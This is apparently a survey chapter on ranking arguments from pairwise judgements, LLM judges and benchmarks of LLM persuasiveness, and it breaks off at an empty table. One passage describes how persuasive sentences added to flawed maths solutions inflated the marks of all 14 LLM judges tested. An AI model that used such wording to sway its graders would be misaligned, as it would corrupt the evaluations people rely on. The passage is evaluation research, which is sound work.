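Even an accurate consensus score can mislead because it hides differences between readers. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue that an argument can have several valid assessments and no single correct one. They want researchers to keep individual judgements and model the different perspectives, partly because a majority vote can exclude smaller groups. Of the 103 argument quality datasets they reviewed, only 24 include individual judgements.

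They also compared how experts, students and crowd workers had rated the same 304 arguments from 1 to 3. A model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average ratings of overall quality would still miss the students' averages by 0.69 points, on a scale that spans only two points. Some of that gap could come from one group being stricter, which pairwise comparisons would cancel out, and some from having only three experts. But strictness can't explain all of it, because the students' ratings were almost unrelated to those of the other two groups. The experts' and crowd workers' ratings did follow the same general trend.

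crowdGPPL partly answers the objection, since it reports personal scores as well as a shared one. In the example above, an analyst could say that A is the strongest argument overall, that A and B divide readers, and that C convinces nobody. A campaigner choosing one leaflet for everyone might want the shared ranking, while someone writing for readers like judge 2 would choose B.

However, the shared score can differ from what most judges prefer, because it's the score for a judge whose weights are all zero, and there may be no such person. Suppose 60 judges have judge 2's weight of −1 and 40 have a weight of 1.5, which average to zero. A still has the higher shared score, but 60 of the 100 judges rank B above it. Workers who judge more pairs also have more influence on the shared score, since the model counts votes, not people. To estimate what share of readers prefer A, an analyst should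 calculate the prediction for each judge and average the results.

The personal scores are also much less reliable than the shared ones. A personal τ of 0.33 means that the model puts about two-thirds of pairs in the right order. For a reader who has not voted, the model can give only the shared ranking, unless it has information about the reader that predicts their taste.

### Limits of the crowd

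Simpson and Gurevych used no worker features in the argument experiment. Habernal and Gurevych had recorded whether workers agreed with the side they were judging, and Romberg and colleagues list this as part of the released data. Adding it to crowdGPPL would directly test whether opinions on a subject explain differences in judgement. Demographic features are less promising. In the sushi experiments, features such as region, age group and gender tended to make predictions slightly worse, except perhaps when there were only five pairs per person. Romberg and colleagues also warn that when each group contains few people, a model can fit a coincidental link between background and taste.

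No model can supply the views of people who never took part. The workers for UKPConvArg1 were in the United States, so a shared score based on their votes may not suit readers in Singapore, even for the debate about Raffles. Among the datasets Romberg and colleagues reviewed, only five selected judges to balance characteristics such as gender or political views. Three excluded judges for disagreeing with the others, which removes minority views along with mistakes. Even with a varied group of judges, combined labels often fail to represent a population's opinions, according to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024).

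Anyone collecting judgements for a particular audience should therefore recruit judges from it. To learn about the judges' individual tastes, it is better to have 100 people judge 100 pairs each than 1,000 people judge ten each. The judges should have enough pairs in common to be compared directly. The collector can then check whether personal scores predict held-out votes better than the shared score does. If they don't, the collector can publish the shared ranking with the split of votes on a sample of pairs, which would still show readers where people disagreed.

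## Using language models as judges

Collecting 100 votes from each of 100 people is expensive, and even a single shared ranking can take thousands of votes. A large language model (LLM) can compare the same arguments instead, and its labels can be used to fit the same Bradley-Terry or Gaussian process models. Only a comparison with human votes can show whether the resulting scores reflect what people find convincing.

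### Twelve models on the Webis arguments

In May 2026, Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight language models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. The models compared the 13,952 argument pairs in Webis-ArgQuality-20 on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, as the crowd workers had done.

Each model received three kinds of prompt. The simplest only asked which argument was stronger in the given respect. A few-shot prompt added three labelled pairs from the same topic: a clear win for the first argument, a clear win for the second and a tie. A chain-of-thought prompt listed criteria, such as whether the premises are relevant, and told the model to think step by step. However, the model could only output "A", "B" or "Tie", so it could not write out its reasoning, which makes this a weak test of whether reasoning helps.

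The models labelled every pair three times at a temperature of 1, so they drew each answer at random according to the probabilities they had calculated. The majority label went into a Bradley-Terry model, and three different labels counted as a tie. The table shows how some of the judges compared with the human labels and scores, averaged over the three qualities.

| Judge | Labels matching the worker's | Pearson correlation of scores | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Same label in all three runs |
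|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, few-shot | 52.9% | 0.473 | 0.477 | 0.327 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, simplest prompt | 50.8% | 0.463 | 0.466 | 0.319 | 91% |
| Olmo2-7B, few-shot | 44.5% | −0.087 | −0.103 | −0.069 | 100% |
| Mistral-22B, few-shot | 42.7% | −0.047 | −0.053 | −0.035 | 35% |
| Always the first argument | 46.9% | 0.103 | 0.121 | 0.081 | |
| Random choice | 35.8% | −0.021 | −0.014 | −0.009 | |

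Llama-70B did best, though its lead over Qwen2.5-72B was not statistically significant. Its τ of 0.327 means it put about 66% of pairs in the same order as the human scores. No prompt was best for every model, and worked examples made most of the smaller models worse.

Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's κ of 0.493 for Llama-70B and call the agreement moderate. Cohen's κ is normally

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

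so random guessing should score about 0. In their results it scores 0.286, and always choosing the first argument scores 0.41 to 0.44. The 0.493 is therefore not on the usual scale. With Llama-70B's agreement rate and the share of each label, the formula above gives about 0.19, which is slight agreement.

Some of the disagreement concerns ties. Workers called a tie in 16% of cases and Llama-70B in only 2%, so the model missed nearly all of the workers' ties. When the worker chose a winner, the model chose the same one 61% to 63% of the time.

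Each human label came from one worker, so even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would fail to match many of the labels. The human scores are less noisy, because each argument was compared with about 22 others. Human scores for logic and style, collected in separate tasks, correlated at 0.63. Independent errors can only weaken a correlation, so a perfect judge should correlate with the human scores at √0.63 (about 0.79) or more. Llama-70B's correlation of 0.47 is well below that. Removing the noise from the human scores would raise it to about 0.6 at most, so much of the gap comes from the model.

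All 12 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, but it is still worth checking any model for the same failures.

### How often people agree with each other

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, provide a human baseline and use a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The arguments, all written by a language model, supported banning single-use plastics. Each of 288 people saw ten of the 50 pairs and chose one argument from each, so each pair received about 58 votes.

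Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56% of the time, while GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs. These figures can't be compared directly, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. Suppose each person sides with the majority with probability p. Two people then agree when both side with the majority or both oppose it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.56

The solution is p = 0.673. If some pairs are more divisive than others, the average p is lower, so a typical person matches the majority at most 67% of the time. This is the figure to compare with the model's 72%.

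GPT-5-mini can also be compared with a single human judge by how often each agrees with a randomly chosen person. If every pair splits people 67 to 33, the model agrees with that person in 0.72 × 0.673 + 0.28 × 0.327, or about 58%, of cases, and another human judge agrees in 56%. On this topic, the model did about as well as one more human judge. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around its 72% runs from roughly 58% to 83%, which is too wide to show that it did better.

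Bamberger and colleagues also left out one person at a time and measured how well that person and the model each matched everyone else. The model did at least as well as the person in 84% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because draws count in its favour and each person had judged only ten pairs.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Ocampo and colleagues describe their models as stable and report that labels differed across runs in at most 7.75% of cases. That figure is the share of pairs on which Mistral-22B, the least stable model, gave three different labels with the few-shot prompt. It gave exactly two matching labels on another 57% of pairs, and the same label all three times on only 35%.

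Most of the other models were much more consistent. In 17 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, all three runs gave identical labels on every pair. This is surprising at a temperature of 1, since a model that only slightly favours one answer should often give another. The runs may have used the same random seed, which fixes the random draws. If so, the perfect scores do not measure the models' stability.

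A judge can be truly stable without being valid. Olmo2-7B gave the same labels in all three runs, but with the few-shot prompt it chose the second argument in 86% to 94% of cases, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the human ranking. It still matched 44.5% of the human labels because people also choose the second argument in about 41% of cases, so the failure was not visible from the agreement rate alone.

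Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) measured this position bias directly in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*. They used pairs of replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. In each pair, the poster had credited one reply with changing their mind, but not the other. They asked four models which reply was more persuasive, with the successful reply first, second or in random order. The last column, calculated from the first two results, gives the smallest possible share of pairs on which the model picked whichever reply came second in both orders.

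| Model | Accuracy, successful reply first | Accuracy, successful reply second | Accuracy, random order | Second reply chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 82% | 56% | at least 51% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31% | 85% | 58% | at least 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38% | 78% | 58% | at least 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | 84% | 60% | at least 49% |

The models ran at a temperature of 0, at which they always give their most probable answer, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have removed the bias. Accuracy in random order was low partly because the correct answer depended on whether one particular person had changed their mind, which is different from convincingness and harder to predict.

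Labruna and colleagues concluded that direct comparison was unreliable and had the models score each reply separately from 1 to 10. But when the models saw only the replies, separate scoring was 54% to 57% accurate, and comparison in random order was more accurate for three of the four models. Showing the models the original post raised the accuracy of separate scoring to between 59% and 62%, but they did not add the post to the comparisons, so it is unclear whether scoring is the better method. The results do show that anyone who uses comparisons has to control the order of the replies.

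### Wording that sways the judge

Swapping the order does not help against text written to influence the judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such text on maths problems, where wording should not affect the mark. They added persuasive sentences to solutions with deliberate errors from six sets of problems, leaving the mathematics unchanged. Fourteen LLM judges marked the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the additions.

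All 14 judges were susceptible to the added sentences, which raised average marks by up to 8%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Telling the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion only partly reduced the effect, and asking it to reason before marking tended to increase it.

Hwang and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison on 100 questions, showing one judge model every pair in both orders. The solutions in one group won 36% of comparisons at first and up to 42% after the additions. The change is modest and the test was small, but the result suggests that pairwise comparison does not remove the problem.

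A judge of arguments is supposed to assess persuasive wording, among other things. A well-placed appeal to authority may convince people too, and if it does, an LLM judge is right to reward it. But there is a risk that the wording affects the LLM more than it affects people, especially if writers know that an LLM will rank their work. One could test this by adding the same sentences to a set of arguments and comparing how much the votes of people and of the LLM change.

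### Weighting a jury of models

Using several LLM judges can reduce the influence of any one model's errors. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group an LLM jury and combines its judgements with an extension of Bradley-Terry. The method uses the probability a model gives to each answer as well as its choice, so a judgement can be recorded as a 55% preference instead of a full win.

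They first remove the effect of position by averaging over both orders. If a judge gives A a 30% chance of winning when it comes first and 80% when it comes second, the corrected figure is 55%. The model for the corrected probabilities is

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_k(s(A) − s(B)))

where the discrimination γ_k measures how sharply judge k responds to a difference in scores. A judge with γ near 0 gives nearly every pair a probability of 50% and has little influence on the scores. The procedure estimates the scores and all the γ values together, without human labels. (Qian and colleagues divide by a parameter σ_k instead of multiplying by γ_k, but the model is the same.) The formula has the same form as the one Shejole and colleagues use for a crowd worker's competence.

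Qian and colleagues tested the method on machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, using eight small open models as judges. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 when every judge had equal weight and 0.484 for CrowdBT. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504. The weighted group therefore did about as well as its best member, which is still useful when nobody knows beforehand which member is best. The estimated γ values correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched the human ratings.

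Discrimination correlated even more strongly, at 0.90, with how rarely a judge's choices formed cycles, so it mainly measures internal consistency. A judge that always prefers the longer text never produces a cycle, because length puts all texts in one order. As Qian and colleagues point out, if most of the jury consistently share such a bias, it remains in the combined ranking, and no method can detect it without outside evidence.

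Language models seem to share many of their judgements. In the Webis test, the scores from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated at 0.83 with each other but at less than 0.5 with the human scores. Agreement between LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that their scores match human judgements.

### Why more data can make a ranking worse

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same formula for γ and show the effect of ignoring differences between judges. Suppose two judges have discriminations of 0.25 and 4, and each casts half the votes. When the true gap between two texts is 1, the first judge picks the better text 56% of the time and the second 98%, for an average of 77%. When the gap is 3, the figures are 68% and almost 100%, for an average of 84%.

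Ordinary Bradley-Terry turns these averages into gaps of 1.22 and 1.66, so the second gap appears to be 1.4 times the first when it is really three times as large. More votes make the estimates more precise but do not correct this error.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10 to 100 items and 5 to 20 judges, calculating 95% confidence intervals for the scores in 500 simulated datasets per setting. With a separate γ for each judge, the intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. With ordinary Bradley-Terry, they contained it less and less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around the wrong values.

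These guarantees assume that the judges follow the formula and that each comparison is independent. If one LLM judges the same pair ten times, it is likely to repeat any misreading of the arguments, so counting its answers as ten independent votes makes the intervals much too narrow. The intervals describe uncertainty about the jury's ranking, so a bias that the whole jury shares does not widen them.

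### BayesJudge step by step

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and LLM votes in one model. The model represents the errors of both kinds of judge and produces a probability for each possible verdict on a pair.

For each pair, the model has a preference θ, which is positive if A is better, and a parameter τ, which sets how likely a tie is. The probabilities of the three verdicts are

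P(A) = e^θ / Z, P(tie) = e^τ / Z, P(B) = e^−θ / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators. With θ = 0.4 and τ = 0, they are 47% for A, 32% for a tie and 21% for B.

A human judge forms one of these verdicts but may report another. The model represents each judge with a confusion matrix, a table of how often each verdict leads to each label. Suppose that when a judge's verdict is A or B, they report it correctly 90% of the time and give each of the other two labels 5% of the time. When their verdict is a tie, they report a tie only 10% of the time, A 45% of the time and B 45% of the time. For the pair above, this judge will answer A with probability 0.47 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.45 + 0.21 × 0.05, or about 58%.

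An LLM judge sees the pair in both orders and has a position bias β, which is negative if it favours the second argument. The formulas for its answers use θ + β in place of θ when A comes first, and θ − β when A comes second. With θ = 0.4 and β = −0.6, the judge picks A 27% of the time when A comes first and 67% when A comes second. The log odds of A against B are 2(θ + β) = −0.4 in the first order and 2(θ − β) = 2.0 in the second. Adding these and dividing by 4 gives θ, while subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β. With only the first order, we could not tell this judge from an unbiased one that slightly prefers B.

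In practice a judge gives one label in each order, so the model has to use Bayes' rule. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes θ can only be 0.8 (A is better), 0 (equal) or −0.8 (B is better), each equally likely beforehand. The table uses the same LLM judge and worker, with τ = 0.

| Votes on the pair | A is better | Equal | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| LLM picks A when A comes second | 49% | 34% | 17% |
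| LLM picks A when A comes first | 66% | 27% | 8% |
| LLM picks A in both orders | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| The same, and the worker picks A | 82% | 16% | 1% |
| LLM picks the second argument in both orders | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| The same, and the worker picks A | 42% | 41% | 16% |

A vote against the judge's bias counts more than one in line with it. If the judge picks the second argument in both orders, its votes favour neither A nor B and only make a close contest more likely. The worker's vote then determines which argument the result favours.

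The bias and the confusion matrices are unknown at first, so BayesJudge estimates them as votes arrive. It keeps many candidate values of β and gives more weight to those under which the LLM's answers were probable. For each worker, it counts the labels given under each verdict. After every pair, it finds the most probable verdict and adds the worker's label to that verdict's row. The initial counts are set as if workers usually report the verdict correctly.

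The method needs a tie option. If people have to choose between A and B and 60% pick A, then perhaps 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. But it could also be that 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the other half see a tie and split their choices in the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases.

In a test on 1,000 simulated comparisons, BayesJudge recovered the simulated biases. On human and LLM judgements of news summaries, its uncertainty was higher where people disagreed more. These tests did not include arguments, for which some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. A confusion matrix treats a reader who consistently prefers personal stories as someone who misreports the shared verdict, much as MACE does. Position is the only LLM bias in the model, so a judge's preference for long arguments would be included in θ as if it were quality.

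BayesJudge also gives each pair of arguments its own θ, so comparisons of A with B and B with C do not affect its estimate for A against C, and it does not rank the arguments. One fix is to set θ to half the difference between the two arguments' scores, which gives the same odds of A against B as Bradley-Terry. The scores could come from a Gaussian process over the text, as in GPPL.

### A procedure for using LLM judges

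The first step is to show each LLM judge every selected pair in both orders, with ties allowed, and to record the two answers separately. Asking the same model about a pair a third and fourth time adds much less information than using a new pair or a different model. The share of pairs on which a judge's answer changes with the order is an early sign of how reliable the judge is. A judge that reverses itself on half of the pairs, as some judges of the Change My View replies did, provides little information about closely matched arguments.

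People should then judge a random sample of the same pairs. Collecting votes from five people on each of 200 pairs would cost about 65 dollars at the rate Habernal and Gurevych paid in 2016. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of around 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, half that of the 50 pairs in the GPT-5-mini study. Having several votes per pair also allows the leave-one-out test that Bamberger and colleagues used. The sample should cover many topics, because a model may do well on arguments about plastics and badly on arguments about religion.

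The third step is to estimate how reliable each judge is. The γ values show which judges are consistent, but only the human sample shows whether their scores predict what people choose. A simple check is to fit

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−b(s(A) − s(B)))

to the human votes, with s as the scores from the LLM jury. If b is 1, the jury's probabilities fit people as they are. If b is 0.3, a gap that the jury treats as an 88% preference corresponds to only 65% among people, and the analyst should shrink the predictions accordingly. If b is close to 0, the scores are useless for this purpose. Adding the difference in length to the formula tests for a bias that all the judges may share. If they overrate long arguments, the weight on length will be negative, and including it partly corrects the predictions.

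The last step is to report how uncertain the ranking is. The analyst can resample the topics in the human sample with replacement, refit b and the weight on length each time, and see how much the predictions vary. Resampling the compared pairs within each topic in the same way and refitting the scores shows which positions in the ranking are stable. If the top five arguments keep changing places, the best use of the remaining budget is to collect more human votes on the ten pairs they form.

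## Ranking persuasive text written by language models

Pairwise labels can also show which language model writes the most convincing arguments. A model can write many arguments for the same task, some more convincing than others, so its score is an average over the texts it might write, of which judges see only a sample.

The simplest method gives each model one Bradley-Terry score and counts every win by its texts as a win for the model. This ignores differences between texts by the same model, so the choice of texts and the calculation of uncertainty need extra care.

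### Making the contest fair

Every model should argue the same sides of the same topics. Otherwise one model could win because it had an easier position to defend. Judges should compare texts that argue the same side of the same topic, which also limits the influence of their own opinions.

Length is harder to control because models differ in how much they write, and it matters because judges tend to prefer longer texts. A word limit helps only if the models keep to it, so researchers need to count the words and replace texts that are too long or too short.

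Length can be part of what makes a model persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. A study can report both how well models argue at matched lengths and how persuasive they are without a length limit.

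Judges shouldn't know which model wrote a text, or whether a person did, because their opinions about AI could affect their votes. Removing the names may not be enough, because a phrase such as "as an AI model" shows that a model wrote the text. Headings and bullet points can also reveal the author, so all the texts should have the same plain layout.

Researchers should also sample each model's texts at random instead of picking good ones, unless the test is for writers who will generate several drafts and use the best. Those writers need to know how good a model's best texts are.

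### One hundred comparisons from ten arguments

Suppose texts by model A win 60 of 100 comparisons with texts by model B. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 50.4% to 69.6%.

Now suppose that model A wrote only ten arguments and judges used each one in ten comparisons. A strong argument wins most of its ten and a weak one loses most, so the results for one argument resemble each other. The within-argument correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if two results for the same argument are no more alike than results for different arguments, and 1 if every argument wins or loses all its comparisons. With m comparisons per argument, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

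design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 100 comparisons carry only as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to 41.5–78.5%. This interval includes 50%, so the results no longer show that A is better.

| Arguments by model A | Comparisons per argument | Total comparisons | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
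| 50 | 2 | 100 | 49.1% to 70.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 41.5% to 78.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 43.2% to 76.8% |

Collecting ten times as many votes on the same ten arguments hardly narrows the interval, because the votes can't show how good A's next argument will be. The intervals for ten arguments are also slightly too narrow because they use the normal curve. A t distribution is more accurate for so few arguments and gives 39% to 81% for the third row.

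A correlation of ρ = 0.3 means that arguments differ substantially. If the overall win rate is 60%, the win rates of individual arguments have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Researchers can estimate ρ from their own data if judges see each argument more than once.

The same reasoning applies when several texts come from one question. In one test in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), each language model wrote 1,320 paragraphs supporting false answers, using eleven persuasion strategies for each of 120 questions. The researchers therefore based their intervals on the 120 questions. An analyst of pairwise labels can similarly resample whole topics, as in the procedure for LLM judges, and refit the model scores each time. This also accounts for B's arguments appearing in several comparisons.

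### Grading how much more persuasive a text is

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) describes an early benchmark of this kind, which matched its texts by having every model rewrite existing ones. Each of its 2,697 pairs contains a short text and a language model's rewrite of it, intended to sound more or less persuasive. The originals came from news, clickbait, political debates, Reddit discussions and appeals for charity. The models were instructed to keep to a similar length, but Llama 3's rewrites differed more in length from the originals than those of GPT-4 and Mixtral did.

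Three people judged each pair. They chose the text with more persuasive language and said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive. Pauli and colleagues converted these answers to numbers from −3 to 3, without a zero, and averaged them. Agreement was 0.61, much higher than in the collections of human arguments described earlier. But these pairs were easier to judge, because a model had altered one text in each pair to make it more or less persuasive. The researchers also replaced 15.9% of the annotations, which came from people who failed test questions or agreed too little with the other annotators.

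Grades contain more information than a simple choice, but they bring back the problem that judges use scales differently. If one judge finds the rewrite heavily more persuasive and two find the original marginally more persuasive, the average is (3 − 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33 in favour of the rewrite, although most of the judges preferred the original.

Pauli and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the average grade from the two texts. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human grades, compared with 0.388 for the difference in length between the texts. It also worked well on sources missing from its training data. Researchers can use it to compare new language models without collecting new human labels.

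The scorer separated the models less clearly than this accuracy might suggest. In a test of five models on 200 new texts, only the smallest, Mistral 7B, differed significantly from the rest at making text more persuasive. Human judges often disagreed that a rewrite had changed a text's persuasiveness in the intended direction. For Reddit discussions, the source closest to the arguments in UKPConvArg1, their choices showed no agreement with the instruction to make a text more persuasive.

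Pauli and colleagues measured persuasive language as a style and distinguished it from convincingness, which they associate with evidence and reasoning. Their benchmark therefore gives a high score to text that sounds persuasive, even if its argument is poor.

### Sounding persuasive and winning the debate

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (August 2026) fitted Bradley-Terry models to two kinds of results from the same debates. Its software, PERSUASIO, staged 192 written debates about the role of government in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 participants were 13 computer science students and three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium: the model alone, a team of cooperating agents, and a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

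A participant won by getting the opponent to concede or withdraw a claim. If nobody had won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a human took part, the debate was a draw and counted as half a win for each side. The first Bradley-Terry model turned these outcomes into what the researchers call a logical ranking.

The second used 9,702 crowd judgements, with seven workers judging each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts. Each pair contained four-turn excerpts from two debates whose first speakers took the same political side. Workers chose which of the two first speakers argued more persuasively, or called a tie.

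The nine language model versions took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking, but a student came first in the logical ranking. The team of GPT-4o agents with a database fell from first to thirteenth. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of participants in opposite orders (Kendall's τ = 0.24). The study concludes that language models' fluent style does not reliably make their arguments logically strong.

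The debate outcomes are weak evidence for that conclusion. No independent referee judged the debates, and the result depended on whether a participant thought it had to concede, so a stubborn participant could seem more logical than it was. The language models also ranked ahead of the students for logic, with an average place of 8 compared with 14.

The crowd's preference for the language models is clearer, but the students were not expert debaters, and some said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The advantage may disappear against stronger opponents. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B had a win rate of 51.2% in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness.

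The number of votes can also make the PERSUASIO ranking look more reliable than it is. Each participant's crowd score depends on 882 votes, but the students took part in fewer than five debates each on average. Workers of different political views, ages and genders produced similar rankings, but they all judged excerpts from the same debates, so their agreement does not show that new debates would produce the same ranking. The study covers only one topic and gives no confidence intervals.

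### Two law graduates and 180 pairs

Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 cases on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four language models wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case. Two law graduates then compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. The arguments in each pair were by different models but supported the same side of the same case.

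The graduates agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, when chance alone would give about 50%. Cohen's κ was 0.116. The table shows how often each graduate preferred each model's argument.

| Author | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 47.8% |

Both graduates put GPT-5.1 first, but they agreed on little else. Suttle and Lillis tested the win rates with binomial tests, which treat each model's 90 comparisons as independent. The first graduate's preference for GPT-5.1 was significant, but the second's was not. However, the 90 comparisons come from only 15 cases, with six in each. If the correlation within a case is 0.3, the interval around the first graduate's 65.6% win rate for GPT-5.1 runs from 50% to 81%, which makes that preference borderline too.

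Suttle and Lillis also had 20 language model set-ups decide the cases after reading one argument from each side. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive author to these LLM judges, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates had a different task, comparing two arguments for the same side rather than choosing between opposing sides. Still, the result suggests that LLM judges may not rank legal writers as lawyers do.

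### Do convincing texts change more minds?

Convincingness rankings would be more useful if they predicted which texts change readers' views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, seems more encouraging because it found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error.

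But a correlation between ratings and agreement across readers does not show that the ratings put messages in the right order. Suppose three readers of message A rate it 9, 7 and 5, and rate their agreement with its claim as 8, 6 and 4. Three readers of message B rate it 8, 6 and 4, and their agreement is 9, 7 and 5. Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and agreement is 0.83. Yet A has the higher average rating, by 7 to 6, while B produces more agreement on average, also by 7 to 6. The correlation could arise because sympathetic readers both like a message and agree with it.

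Ranking requires rated persuasiveness to correlate with actual effect across messages, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The message rated more persuasive had the larger actual effect in only 58% of 151 pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared language models by their effect on people's attitudes in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two survey experiments, they randomly assigned 19,145 people to a conversation with a chatbot or to a control group. The chatbots tried to change participants' views on raising the minimum wage or on letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees. In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, each chatbot argued against the participant's own view. The table shows how many percentage points more likely participants were to take the chatbot's side than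 people in the control group, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 (5.4) | 20.3 (5.2) | 18.7 (5.1) |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 (4.0) | 11.0 (2.9) | 15.6 (2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.7) | 14.7 (4.2) |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 (2.3) | 13.7 (4.0) | 11.8 (3.0) |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, as they had also found with a slightly older set of models. But the ranking depends on the prompt. GPT-5 has the highest estimate with the simple prompt and the lowest with the information prompt. The standard errors are large partly because they allow for differences between the two issues and the two sides. On the minimum wage alone, Claude's effect (16.7 points) was clearly larger than Grok's (10.7 points), each with a standard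 error of 1.4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were less than one point apart.

The study reports no ratings of convincingness, so it can't show whether people would have ranked the models in the same order. One result hints that they might not have. GPT-5.2 rated how much each conversation used ten persuasion strategies, and conversations with more named sources and numbers did not change attitudes more, whereas the workers who judged UKPConvArg1 often favored facts and statistics. But the chatbots did not use the strategies at random. For example, suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, was the strategy most strongly associated with attitude change, but a chatbot may do that mainly when someone already seems to agree.

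Two studies measured both how compelling people found the text and how much it changed their opinions, in the same conversations or debates. The first, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest travel. Participants gave their opinions before and after, and also rated how compelling the model's replies were. The ratings differed substantially between models. DeepSeek V3.1 did well, and GPT-5 did significantly worse than the others on most of the qualities rated, but the models did not differ significantly in how they changed opinions.

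That result gives a reason not to use ratings as a substitute for measuring belief change, but it doesn't show that the models had equal effects. The researchers tested each of 12 topics separately, with only about 43 people per model in each discussion group, so they could easily have missed moderate differences. The models were also acting as discussion partners and had no instruction to persuade.

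In the second study, by contrast, Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their position before and after each debate, and found that they tended to move towards the side they had judged the winner. This links the two outcomes within a person, but it has the same weakness as the correlation of 0.41, because raters who felt drawn to one side may have both declared it the winner and moved towards it.

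A direct test would have one group compare the texts and a second group read one randomly assigned text each and report their opinions. Researchers could then correlate the two sets of results across texts. The test would be expensive because detecting a difference of five percentage points in agreement between two texts four times out of five would take about 1,570 readers per text if opinions are evenly split. Asking for opinions beforehand would reduce that number.

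Language models would be cheaper than human readers, but they don't reliably change their minds the way people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used online discussions in which people had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The strongest cues were the same for models and people, but people were more influenced by new content and assertive language, while models were more influenced by formatting and closeness to the topic. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

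### Nine evaluations and fifteen models

Different evaluations of persuasiveness often rank the same models differently. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published methods on fifteen language models, using the same simulated reader and LLM judge wherever a method needed one. The tasks included arguing for an opinion, rewriting a text, defending a false claim, and playing a con artist who asks for money. Seven models came first on at least one method, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two and last on another.

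Eight of the methods gave consistent results when the researchers split the test items in half, but the average rank correlation between them was only 0.25 (95% interval 0 to 0.50). The table shows how this average changes under different conditions.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
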